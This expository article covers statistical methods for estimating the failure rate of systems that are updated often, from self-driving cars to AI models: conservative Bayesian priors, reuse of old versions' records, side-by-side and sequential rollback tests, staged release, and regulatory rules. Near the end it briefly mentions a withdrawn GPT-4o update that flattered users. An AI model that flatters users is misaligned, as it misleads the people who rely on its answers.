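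Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and if the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

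Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A classical test, which uses no evidence besides the car's driving record, requires 275 million fatality-free miles to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality.

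Now suppose that the developers aimed for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and that before road testing the assessor is 90% sure they succeeded. In the least favourable prior, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Assuming a far more dangerous car would be less cautious, because road testing would soon expose it. The number of failure-free miles needed is approximately

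n = ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g)

where C is the required confidence, θ is the prior belief that the car meets the goal, p is the target rate and g is the goal. With θ at 90%, the answer is 69 million miles. With θ at 10%, it is 476 million, far more than the classical test requires.

The saving depends on a sound argument for the 90% prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this argument could rest on a separate safety system that uses no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check a simple system by conventional methods. But they say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a target of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000, a 90% prior belief reduces the required test distance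 from about 3,000 miles to about 830.

No test, however long, can support a claim that the car is better than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also warns that the least favourable prior depends on the question. A prior that is cautious for estimating the chance of meeting a target may be optimistic for estimating the average failure rate. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly.

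### Why the old version's failure rate is not a cautious assumption

Some regulators already accept arguments based on an older system. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. French law on railway safety requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the one before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) set out to work out formally what such claims imply, which they found nobody seemed to have done.

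They warn against treating the old version's probabilities as a cautious prior for the new version, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. This prior is cautious before any tests, but afterwards it can lead to conclusions that are too optimistic.

Suppose an assessor thinks the old version fails either once in 10,000 demands or once in 100, with equal probability, and uses those probabilities as the prior for the new version. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands, so the assessor starts with 50% confidence that the new version meets it. The new version then passes 1,000 tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 90% chance of passing them all, while one that fails once in 100 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The assessor's confidence therefore rises above 99.9%.

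But if the old version was the bad one, the update may have improved it only to just above the target. Such a system has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the correct confidence in that case is

0.905 / (0.905 + 0.368) = 71%

In this example, the new version is never worse than the old one. The update has made a substandard version better and therefore harder to detect, so reaching 95% confidence takes about 3,300 tests, compared with about 300 under the old version's probabilities.

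Littlewood and colleagues also give an example with a continuous range of failure rates for the old version, averaging about 1,000 failures per million demands. The table shows the expected failures per million demands for the new version after it passes a series of tests. I calculated the second column from their prior, and the other estimates are theirs.

| Tests passed by the new version | Old version's distribution as prior | Worst case if the new version is certainly no worse | Worst case if the assessor is 90% sure |
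|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

Even when the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, using the old distribution after 100,000 tests gives an estimate about a third of the worst-case one. If the assessor is only 90% certain, no number of tests can bring the worst-case estimate below 86 failures per million. In that worst case, the remaining 10% of doubt falls on the possibilities in which the old version was most reliable.

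Knowing too little about the old version also limits what testing the new one can show. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but knows nothing more precise. Both versions might then fail almost once in 1,000 demands, so the worst-case estimate for the new version never falls below that rate, however many tests it passes.

Littlewood and colleagues' remedy is to justify a belief that the old version had some chance of being much better, or even free of faults. If that chance is 50%, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, 10,000 passed tests bring the worst-case estimate down to 37 failures per million. This suits simple nuclear protection software better than a large AI model, which may never be free of failures.

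### Which beliefs about an update let old evidence count

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough for 95% confidence if nobody changes the car. After an update, the number of further miles needed depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is completely certain, all the old miles count and the new version needs no more. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% certainty about 170 million.

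A 1% doubt therefore requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original test. The figure for 80% is even more surprising, because an assessor who was 90% sure that the new version met the developers' goal could ignore the old record and require only 69 million miles of testing. The calculation for the update does not assume any such belief about the new version itself.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) adds that belief. The following figures apply its formulas to a target of one fatality in 100 million miles and a goal 100 times stricter. The old version has driven 75.5 million miles without a fatality, which would be enough for 95% confidence if nobody had changed it.

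| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed with a 90% belief in the goal for the old version only | New miles needed with that belief for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 21 million | 12 million |
| 95% | 79 million | 51 million |
| 80% | 193 million | 88 million |

An assessor with a 90% belief in the new version who ignored the old record would need 75.5 million miles. Including the old record reduces that by about a third if the assessor has 95% confidence in the update, but increases it if the confidence is 80%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* recommends comparing the results with and without such a record rather than simply discarding it.

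More success with the old version can also reduce confidence in the new one. With 95% confidence in the update and a 90% belief in both versions, 460 million fatality-free miles on the old version reduce the number required for the new one to about 17 million. But with 7.55 billion fatality-free miles on the old version, the new one needs about 87 million.

This happens because the assessor has said only that the update is probably harmless overall, not that it is harmless if the old version was excellent. In the worst case, the 5% doubt falls on the case where the old version is nearly perfect and its replacement just misses the target. The longer the old version runs without a fatality, the more probable that combination becomes. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

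Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, rule it out with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, the new version is no worse with probability q. If the old version has a very long failure-free record, the worst-case confidence in the new version after n failure-free miles of its own is approximately

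q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−(p − g)n))

Before the new version has driven any miles, this equals q. An assessor who is 95% sure of the improvement can therefore be 95% confident in the new version from the old version's record, and more miles driven by the old version never reduce that confidence.

The formula is the same as for a single version, except that q replaces θ. So at most, a long record lets the assessor rely on the belief that the update did no harm instead of the belief that the developers met their goal. If the assessor is 95% sure of the first belief but only 70% sure of the second, the record saves 212 million miles of testing at the target in the table. If the assessor is 90% sure of both, it saves nothing. The theorem covers only the limit of a very long old record, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left shorter records for later work.

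The stronger assumption, unconditional improvement, needs more evidence than a new method's good track record. Suppose history shows that a randomly chosen system built by the new method is at least as safe as one built by an older method 95% of the time. This does not justify the assumption, because the exceptions may be cases in which the older system was unusually good. An analysis of one specific change can justify it. If engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one would have too. Its rate of dangerous failures then cannot be higher than the old system's, whatever that rate was. Some doubt remains, because the engineers may have made a mistake in the analysis or the design.

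All of these replacement theorems assume that neither version has failed. For a version that has failed and been repaired, Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. If every failure probability is equally likely at the start, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. With one failure on the record, the same chance requires 9,229 demands in total. A rule that resets the record after every change therefore discards evidence of failures as well as successes.

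### Proven-in-use rules

Safety standards call evidence from past operation "proven in use". According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only from an identical system in identical conditions. An earlier version's record therefore doesn't count as evidence for modified software. The same is true under the UK nuclear rule.

Salako and colleagues consider this too strict. Even a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but they say this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, only less so. Ignoring the old record matters most when the reliability target is so demanding that developers could never build up such a record again with the new version. The strict rule does avoid the need to quantify the loss of relevance, which they admit is the hard part.

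The Ariane 5 rocket illustrates why conditions must be identical. Engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4, believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues note that this belief was wrong. They treat moving an unchanged system to a new environment as mathematically equivalent to replacing a system in the same environment, so the same theorems and warnings apply.

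In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) objects to using a single failure rate, even in conservative Bayesian inference. A car's average accident rate depends on how much it drives on motorways and how much in cities, just as the AI assistant's failure rate depended on its mix of emails and spreadsheets. Popov would estimate a rate for each type of driving condition from the whole fleet's data, then combine these rates according to where each car drives.

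Dividing the old record would make it clearer which parts still apply after a move, but it leaves fewer miles to support each estimate, which is a serious problem when accidents are rare. Popov demonstrated the method on invented examples because he could not find an accident database with enough detail.

### Could anyone justify these beliefs for a retrained model?

One reason to give a retrained model some credit is that its developers meant to improve it and usually tested it before release. Littlewood and colleagues argue that programmers fixing ordinary bugs succeed more often than they make things worse, so 50% confidence that a fix improved the software would be cautious. Even that figure is harder to justify for retraining, because some updates to language models have caused more regressions than gains. The purpose of the change also matters. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point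 out that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer.

Even if 50% confidence were justified, it would be of little use. In the example where the old version has driven 75.5 million miles and the assessor believes only that the old version meets the goal, the new version would need to drive about 330 million miles of its own. To save a substantial amount of testing, the assessor needs confidence of 95% or more.

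Salako and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the history of similar systems. A developer could count how many past updates did harm, but would need 59 harmless updates in a row to show with 95% confidence that at most one update in 20 is harmful, and 299 to show that at most one in 100 is. A developer who updates monthly would need about five years to reach 59 and 25 years to reach 299, and would have to assume that future updates resemble past ones.

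Someone would also have to show that each of those updates was harmless. This is feasible for common failures, such as wrong answers to routine questions, but for rare and severe failures it is the same problem the assessor is trying to solve. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had stated their confidence in an improvement as a number.

The most promising argument relies on parts of the system that developers do not retrain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system could keep a car's overall accident rate roughly constant while its machine-learning software changes. A chatbot's developers might similarly keep a fixed check that blocks payments above a set limit, whatever the model recommends. If the check works every time, retraining cannot cause a payment above the limit, and the check's old record remains good evidence for that narrow claim.

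Most checks are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the errors a safety system has to catch. A filter may miss new kinds of errors, so more dangerous errors can reach users even if the retrained model makes fewer of them, as happened with the driver who trusted an improved car too much.

If developers add a filter to a frozen model and the filter can only block answers, every dangerous answer that gets through would also have reached the user before. The assessor therefore has good grounds to assume unconditional improvement for dangerous answers. This argument does not cover all failures, because the filter may also block correct answers. It also no longer holds if the developers retrain the model at the same time, because the new model may give dangerous answers where the old one did not.

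## How can the failure rate of a frequently updated AI model be estimated?

An old version's record provides little evidence about its replacement unless someone can show that the update did not make the model less reliable. Developers must therefore judge a new version mainly by its own use and by comparisons with earlier versions. They can estimate each version's failure rate separately, pool data from several versions, run the old and new versions side by side, or monitor the new version and withdraw it if it fails too often. All four methods need the same kind of record.

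### The record

Pan and colleagues want engineers to define in advance what counts as a failure, then record each failure with its severity, the amount of use, the exact version and the repair that followed. For an AI agent that handles expense claims, the record might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The agent pays a claim that breaks the rules, refuses a valid one, or acts without permission |
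| Severity | Serious if money has left the company, minor if a person caught the error first |
| Exposure | 412,000 claims handled |
| Version | Model, instructions, tools, filters, serving software and settings |
| Change log | 3 March: retrained model; 9 March: new currency tool |

The definition of failure has to cover the agent's conduct as well as its results. Pan and colleagues count a correct payment made without authorisation as a failure, but count it as a success when an agent notices missing information and passes the claim to a person. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. This rule is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be an explanation made up after the fact.

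Developers need to keep the same definition of failure for every version, or regrade the old records when they change it. The records should also identify the test and the grader, since Pan and colleagues warn that results vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and who or what judges them. Zheng and colleagues consider the share of tasks that go wrong more meaningful for chatbots than time, so the examples below measure exposure in tasks.

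Failures should be counted separately at each level of severity, because a combined score can hide serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. By that formula, an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and one that does serious harm in 1% of tasks both score 0.01. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, and treat any deterioration in safety as breaching a hard constraint.

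### Estimating each version alone

The most cautious approach ignores every earlier version. If the current one has completed n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate λ at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = 3.0/n

For 2 million tasks, the bound is 1.5 failures per million.

Suppose the developers replace the version at that point, and a particular harm should happen at most once in 100 million tasks. The bound is 150 times that limit, so it can't show that the version meets the limit. A version that causes the harm once per million tasks, 100 times the limit, has a 14% chance of being replaced without ever causing it. Lowering the bound to the limit would take 300 million tasks without a failure, as many as 150 such versions complete.

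The method works much better for common failures. The 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 17.0 after ten. A version with ten failures in 2 million tasks has an estimated rate of 5 per million and an upper bound of 8.5 per million, which is precise enough for many decisions.

However, n should include only tasks in which someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers check only a random 20,000 of the 2 million tasks and find no failures, the result supports a bound of 150 failures per million tasks, not 1.5. The bound also takes time to tighten. A version with no failures in its first 1,000 tasks could still have a failure rate of three per thousand.

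### Pooling several versions

Data from earlier versions can help estimate a new version's failure rate if the rates follow a pattern. Suppose four successive versions each handled 100,000 tasks and failed on 40, 30, 22 and 16 of them. An exponential trend fitted to these counts falls by about 26% per version and predicts 12 failures for the fifth. If the expected count were exactly 12, the actual count would be between 6 and 19 about 95% of the time.

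That range is too narrow because the trend is based on only four counts, each affected by chance, and because one retraining may help more than another. The table adds these uncertainties one at a time. Its last row assumes that versions' true failure rates vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 30%.

| Uncertainty included | Approximate 95% range for the fifth version |
|---|---|
| Chance in the fifth count | 6 to 19 |
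| Also chance in the first four counts | 4 to 23 |
| Also variation between versions | 2 to 30 |

Four versions are too few to estimate the 30% figure. The invented counts lie almost exactly on the fitted curve, but such a close fit would be luck even if versions did not vary at all. An analyst with a short history has to take the figure from similar products or try several values.

Suppose the fifth version fails on 35 tasks. The probability of a count that high is about one in 20 million under the assumptions behind the narrowest range, and only about 1% under those behind the widest. Refitting the trend to all five counts gives a decline of 8% per version, which could easily be chance, so one bad update has removed most of the evidence for steady improvement. The new trend forecasts 22 failures for the sixth version, with a range from about 5 to more than 50.

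The number of failures in the sixth version depends largely on why the fifth was worse. If the developers find the cause and undo it, the old trend suggests about 9 failures. If the cause remains while everything else improves as before, the trend suggests about 26. The failure counts can't show which case is more likely, but the change log might.

Pooling is more useful once the new version has some use of its own. Say the fifth version has failed five times in its first 10,000 tasks, which is 50 per 100,000, against the 12 that the trend predicted. With the widest range in the table, the past deserves about as much weight as 28,000 tasks with 3.3 failures. Adding the two records together gives

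(3.3 + 5) / (28,000 + 10,000) = 22 per 100,000

If the version keeps failing at the same rate, the estimate rises to 42 per 100,000 after 100,000 tasks, because the new evidence outweighs the old. An analyst who assumed that versions did not vary around the trend would give data from past versions the weight of about 110,000 tasks, and would still estimate only 15 per 100,000 after the first five failures. The assumed variation therefore determines how quickly the estimate responds to a bad update.

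For rare harms, pooling data across versions helps only if all the versions are assumed to have the same failure rate, and retraining makes that assumption doubtful. Under that assumption, four versions with 2 million failure-free tasks each would give an upper bound of 0.4 failures per million tasks. A change in users' tasks can also shift the trend, so the analyst should keep separate counts for each type of task and compare versions on a fixed mix.

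### Running the old and new versions side by side

Developers can avoid relying on a trend by assigning tasks at random to the old version or the new one over the same period. Changes in the season, the users or the news then affect both groups alike. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85(p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ is the rate the developers want to be able to detect. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a real change of the chosen size.

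| Old failure rate | Tasks in each group to detect a doubling | Tasks in each group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 100,000 | 118,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 per million | 23.5 million | 432 million |
| 1 per 100 million | 2.4 billion | 43 billion |

In every row, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new. Running the test to its end is acceptable when a failure is a clumsy email, but unjustifiable when it is a serious injury.

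These figures assume that failures are independent. If failures typically come in clusters of five, each version needs about five times as many tasks, or 590,000 in the first row. Developers should also assign each user, rather than each request, to a version, because switching mid-conversation would mix the versions' effects.

A test that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't show that an update is safe. Suppose the old version fails 24 times and the new one 30 times in 118,000 tasks each. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the new version's failure rate could be from 27% lower to 114% higher. To rule out a doubling, developers would need the upper end of this range to be below a 100% increase before release.

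Where possible, testing both versions on the same tasks is more efficient than testing them on separate ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 shared cases, the new version had 60 gains and 40 regressions. The improvement is 2.0 standard errors from zero when the versions are compared case by case, but would be only 1.6 if each had been tested on its own 1,000 cases. The versions can also be compared on real requests through shadow deployment, in which the new version handles copies of the requests while users see only the old version's answers.

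Shadow deployment protects users from the new version's mistakes, but it works better for testing answers than for testing actions. An agent that books a flight has to see the airline's reply before its next step, and the old and new versions can't both make the same booking. Shadow deployment also can't show how people will behave once they have the new version. They may trust it more or give it harder work.

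### When to roll back an update

Developers usually look at a test's results before it finishes. If they stop at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, from 5% with one check to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks.

Sequential tests set their limits with continual checking in mind. The best-known one, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares how well two failure rates explain the record so far. Suppose the old version's rate is known to be 20 per 100,000 and the developers want to catch a doubling. They accept a 5% chance of withdrawing an update that changed nothing and a 20% chance of keeping one that doubled the rate. After N tasks, the rule is to roll back if the number of failures is at least

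4 + N/3,466

and to accept the update if the number is at most N/3,466 − 2.2. Between the two limits, testing continues.

| Tasks completed | Failures expected at the old rate | Failures expected at double the rate | Accept the update at | Roll back at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 2 | too early | 6 or more |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 or more |
| 25,000 | 5 | 10 | 4 or fewer | 12 or more |
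| 50,000 | 10 | 20 | 12 or fewer | 19 or more |

The test takes about 22,000 tasks on average if the update changed nothing and somewhat under 30,000 if it doubled the failure rate. If the update increased the rate tenfold, the test triggers a rollback after about 2,600 tasks. It needs fewer tasks than the side-by-side test partly because it can stop early and partly because it treats the old rate as known. If the users or their tasks have changed since the developers measured that rate, the test will count any resulting rise or fall in the failure rate as an effect of the update.

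False alarms add up when updates are frequent. A team that releases a harmless update every month has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least one in a year, and more if it applies the rule to several kinds of failure at once. Raising the limits reduces false alarms but delays the response to real problems. Monitoring should continue after an update passes, because a fault in the serving software can raise the failure rate without any new release. A long good record can hide a sudden decline, so a common solution is to restart the count whenever the evidence favours the old rate.

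Severe failures need a different rule, since the aim is to prevent them rather than wait for six to occur. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the risk grows, starting with more logging and moving on to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the system. They would judge the monitoring by the severe actions it missed, its false alarms, how long it took to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stopped before they had any outside effect. For severe failures, an independent check that blocks an unsafe payment is more useful than a precise estimate of how often the agent attempts one.

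A rollback also restores only the software, so it cannot unsend an email or recover a deleted file. If an agent has a lasting memory, false information stored there may remain after the old version is restored. Developers therefore need to test the rollback as well as the update, and to make consequential actions reversible where they can.

### Staged release

Software firms often give an update to a small share of users first, then widen the release if nothing goes wrong. If a product handles a million tasks a day, releasing an update to 1% of users provides 10,000 tasks a day for testing. At the failure rate in the last example, the sequential test would usually reach a decision in about three days. If the update doubled the failure rate, it would cause about six extra failures in that time, compared with 600 if everyone had received it at once.

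A staged release helps less as failures become rarer. If the old rate is 1 per million, detecting a doubling takes about 5.6 million tasks, or a year and a half with 1% of users on the new version. The version would be obsolete long before then. A staged release still limits the damage from a severe failure that appears early, but a first week without observed failures gives little evidence about harms that happen once in a million tasks.

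The first users also need to resemble the rest. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who know the product well, so developers should choose at least some of the early group at random. Some failures surface only after the stage has ended, such as a wrong figure in a tax return that nobody checks for months.

Popov describes a similar proposal for self-driving cars, in which companies would deploy a limited fleet after a preliminary safety assessment and use its data to improve the cars gradually. He thinks the usual periodic safety reviews, often a year or more apart, are too slow. His method uses a separate accident rate for each driving condition, so a company could recall only the cars at high risk. Waymo, by contrast, recalled its entire robotaxi fleet after an accident in Phoenix.

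Many firms also track a change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem serious enough to need a rollback or an urgent repair. It measures how often updates go wrong, not how often the product fails in use. If 3 of a team's last 24 releases needed a rollback, its change failure rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 32%. The rate can help a team decide how cautiously to stage the next release. But it can also fall because the team split its work into many trivial releases or because nobody noticed the problems.

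### Failures that nobody reports

All of these methods are less reliable when failures go unreported. If users report only one failure in ten, 2 million tasks with no reported failures support an upper bound of 15 failures per million tasks instead of 1.5.

Developers can estimate the share of failures that users report by having reviewers examine a random sample of tasks. Suppose the reviewers check 10,000 tasks and find 50 failures, five of which users had reported. The estimated reporting share is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. If users sent in 300 reports over the whole period, the true number of failures could be from about 1,400 to 9,000. For common failures, the sample alone gives a better estimate of the rate, 50 per 10,000 tasks. Rare failures probably won't appear in the sample, so developers have to rely on user reports without knowing how many failures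 go unreported.

Even when the same users report on two versions, their reports give a reliable comparison only if they notice the same share of each version's failures. Suppose the old version fails 20 times and users notice half of the failures, while the new one fails 40 times but its answers are so convincing that users notice a quarter. Each version then receives ten reports. Reviewers who don't know which version produced an answer can detect the difference in failures, provided they check the facts instead of only rating how good the answer looks.

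Developers often use another AI model to review far more answers than people could. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A grader based on the model it checks may therefore miss the errors that model is most prone to make. Developers need human-checked cases to measure how many failures the grader misses, and should measure again whenever either model changes.

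### Rules on retesting after an update

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said that it would let behavioural problems block a release even when standard comparisons looked good, and that it would add a trial stage for volunteers. After bugs in how it served its models, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that users reach. Both promises are self-imposed, and neither includes a maximum failure rate that outsiders could check.

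Medical devices come under more formal rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified updates in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA issued a new edition of the guidance in August 2025.

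The 2024 text recommends keeping to a small number of specific changes, each with its own performance test and acceptance criteria set in advance. Retraining on new data can qualify if the data comes from the same kinds of patients and inputs. The manufacturer should say how often it expects to update, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every device will receive the same one. A manufacturer that makes a planned change without following the testing protocol will probably need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on laws and regulations that are.

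Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents a manufacturer from looking at the results and then choosing a test that the update passes. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, it must use the version of the existing device that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This can help prevent slow decline. If developers compared each update only with the one before and tolerated a 10% higher failure rate each time, the rate could grow 2.6-fold in ten updates. However, a later version can become the new reference once the FDA has cleared it in a further submission.

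Such plans fit generative AI less easily because the manufacturer may not control the model inside its product. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that another company may update the model after the device is released. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards but sets no policy.

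Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal under discussion to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for an error that happens once in 5,000 tasks and that someone will notice, because monitoring can reveal a bad update within days. But for a harm that should happen only once in 100 million tasks, monitoring may not reveal a bad update until a patient has been injured.
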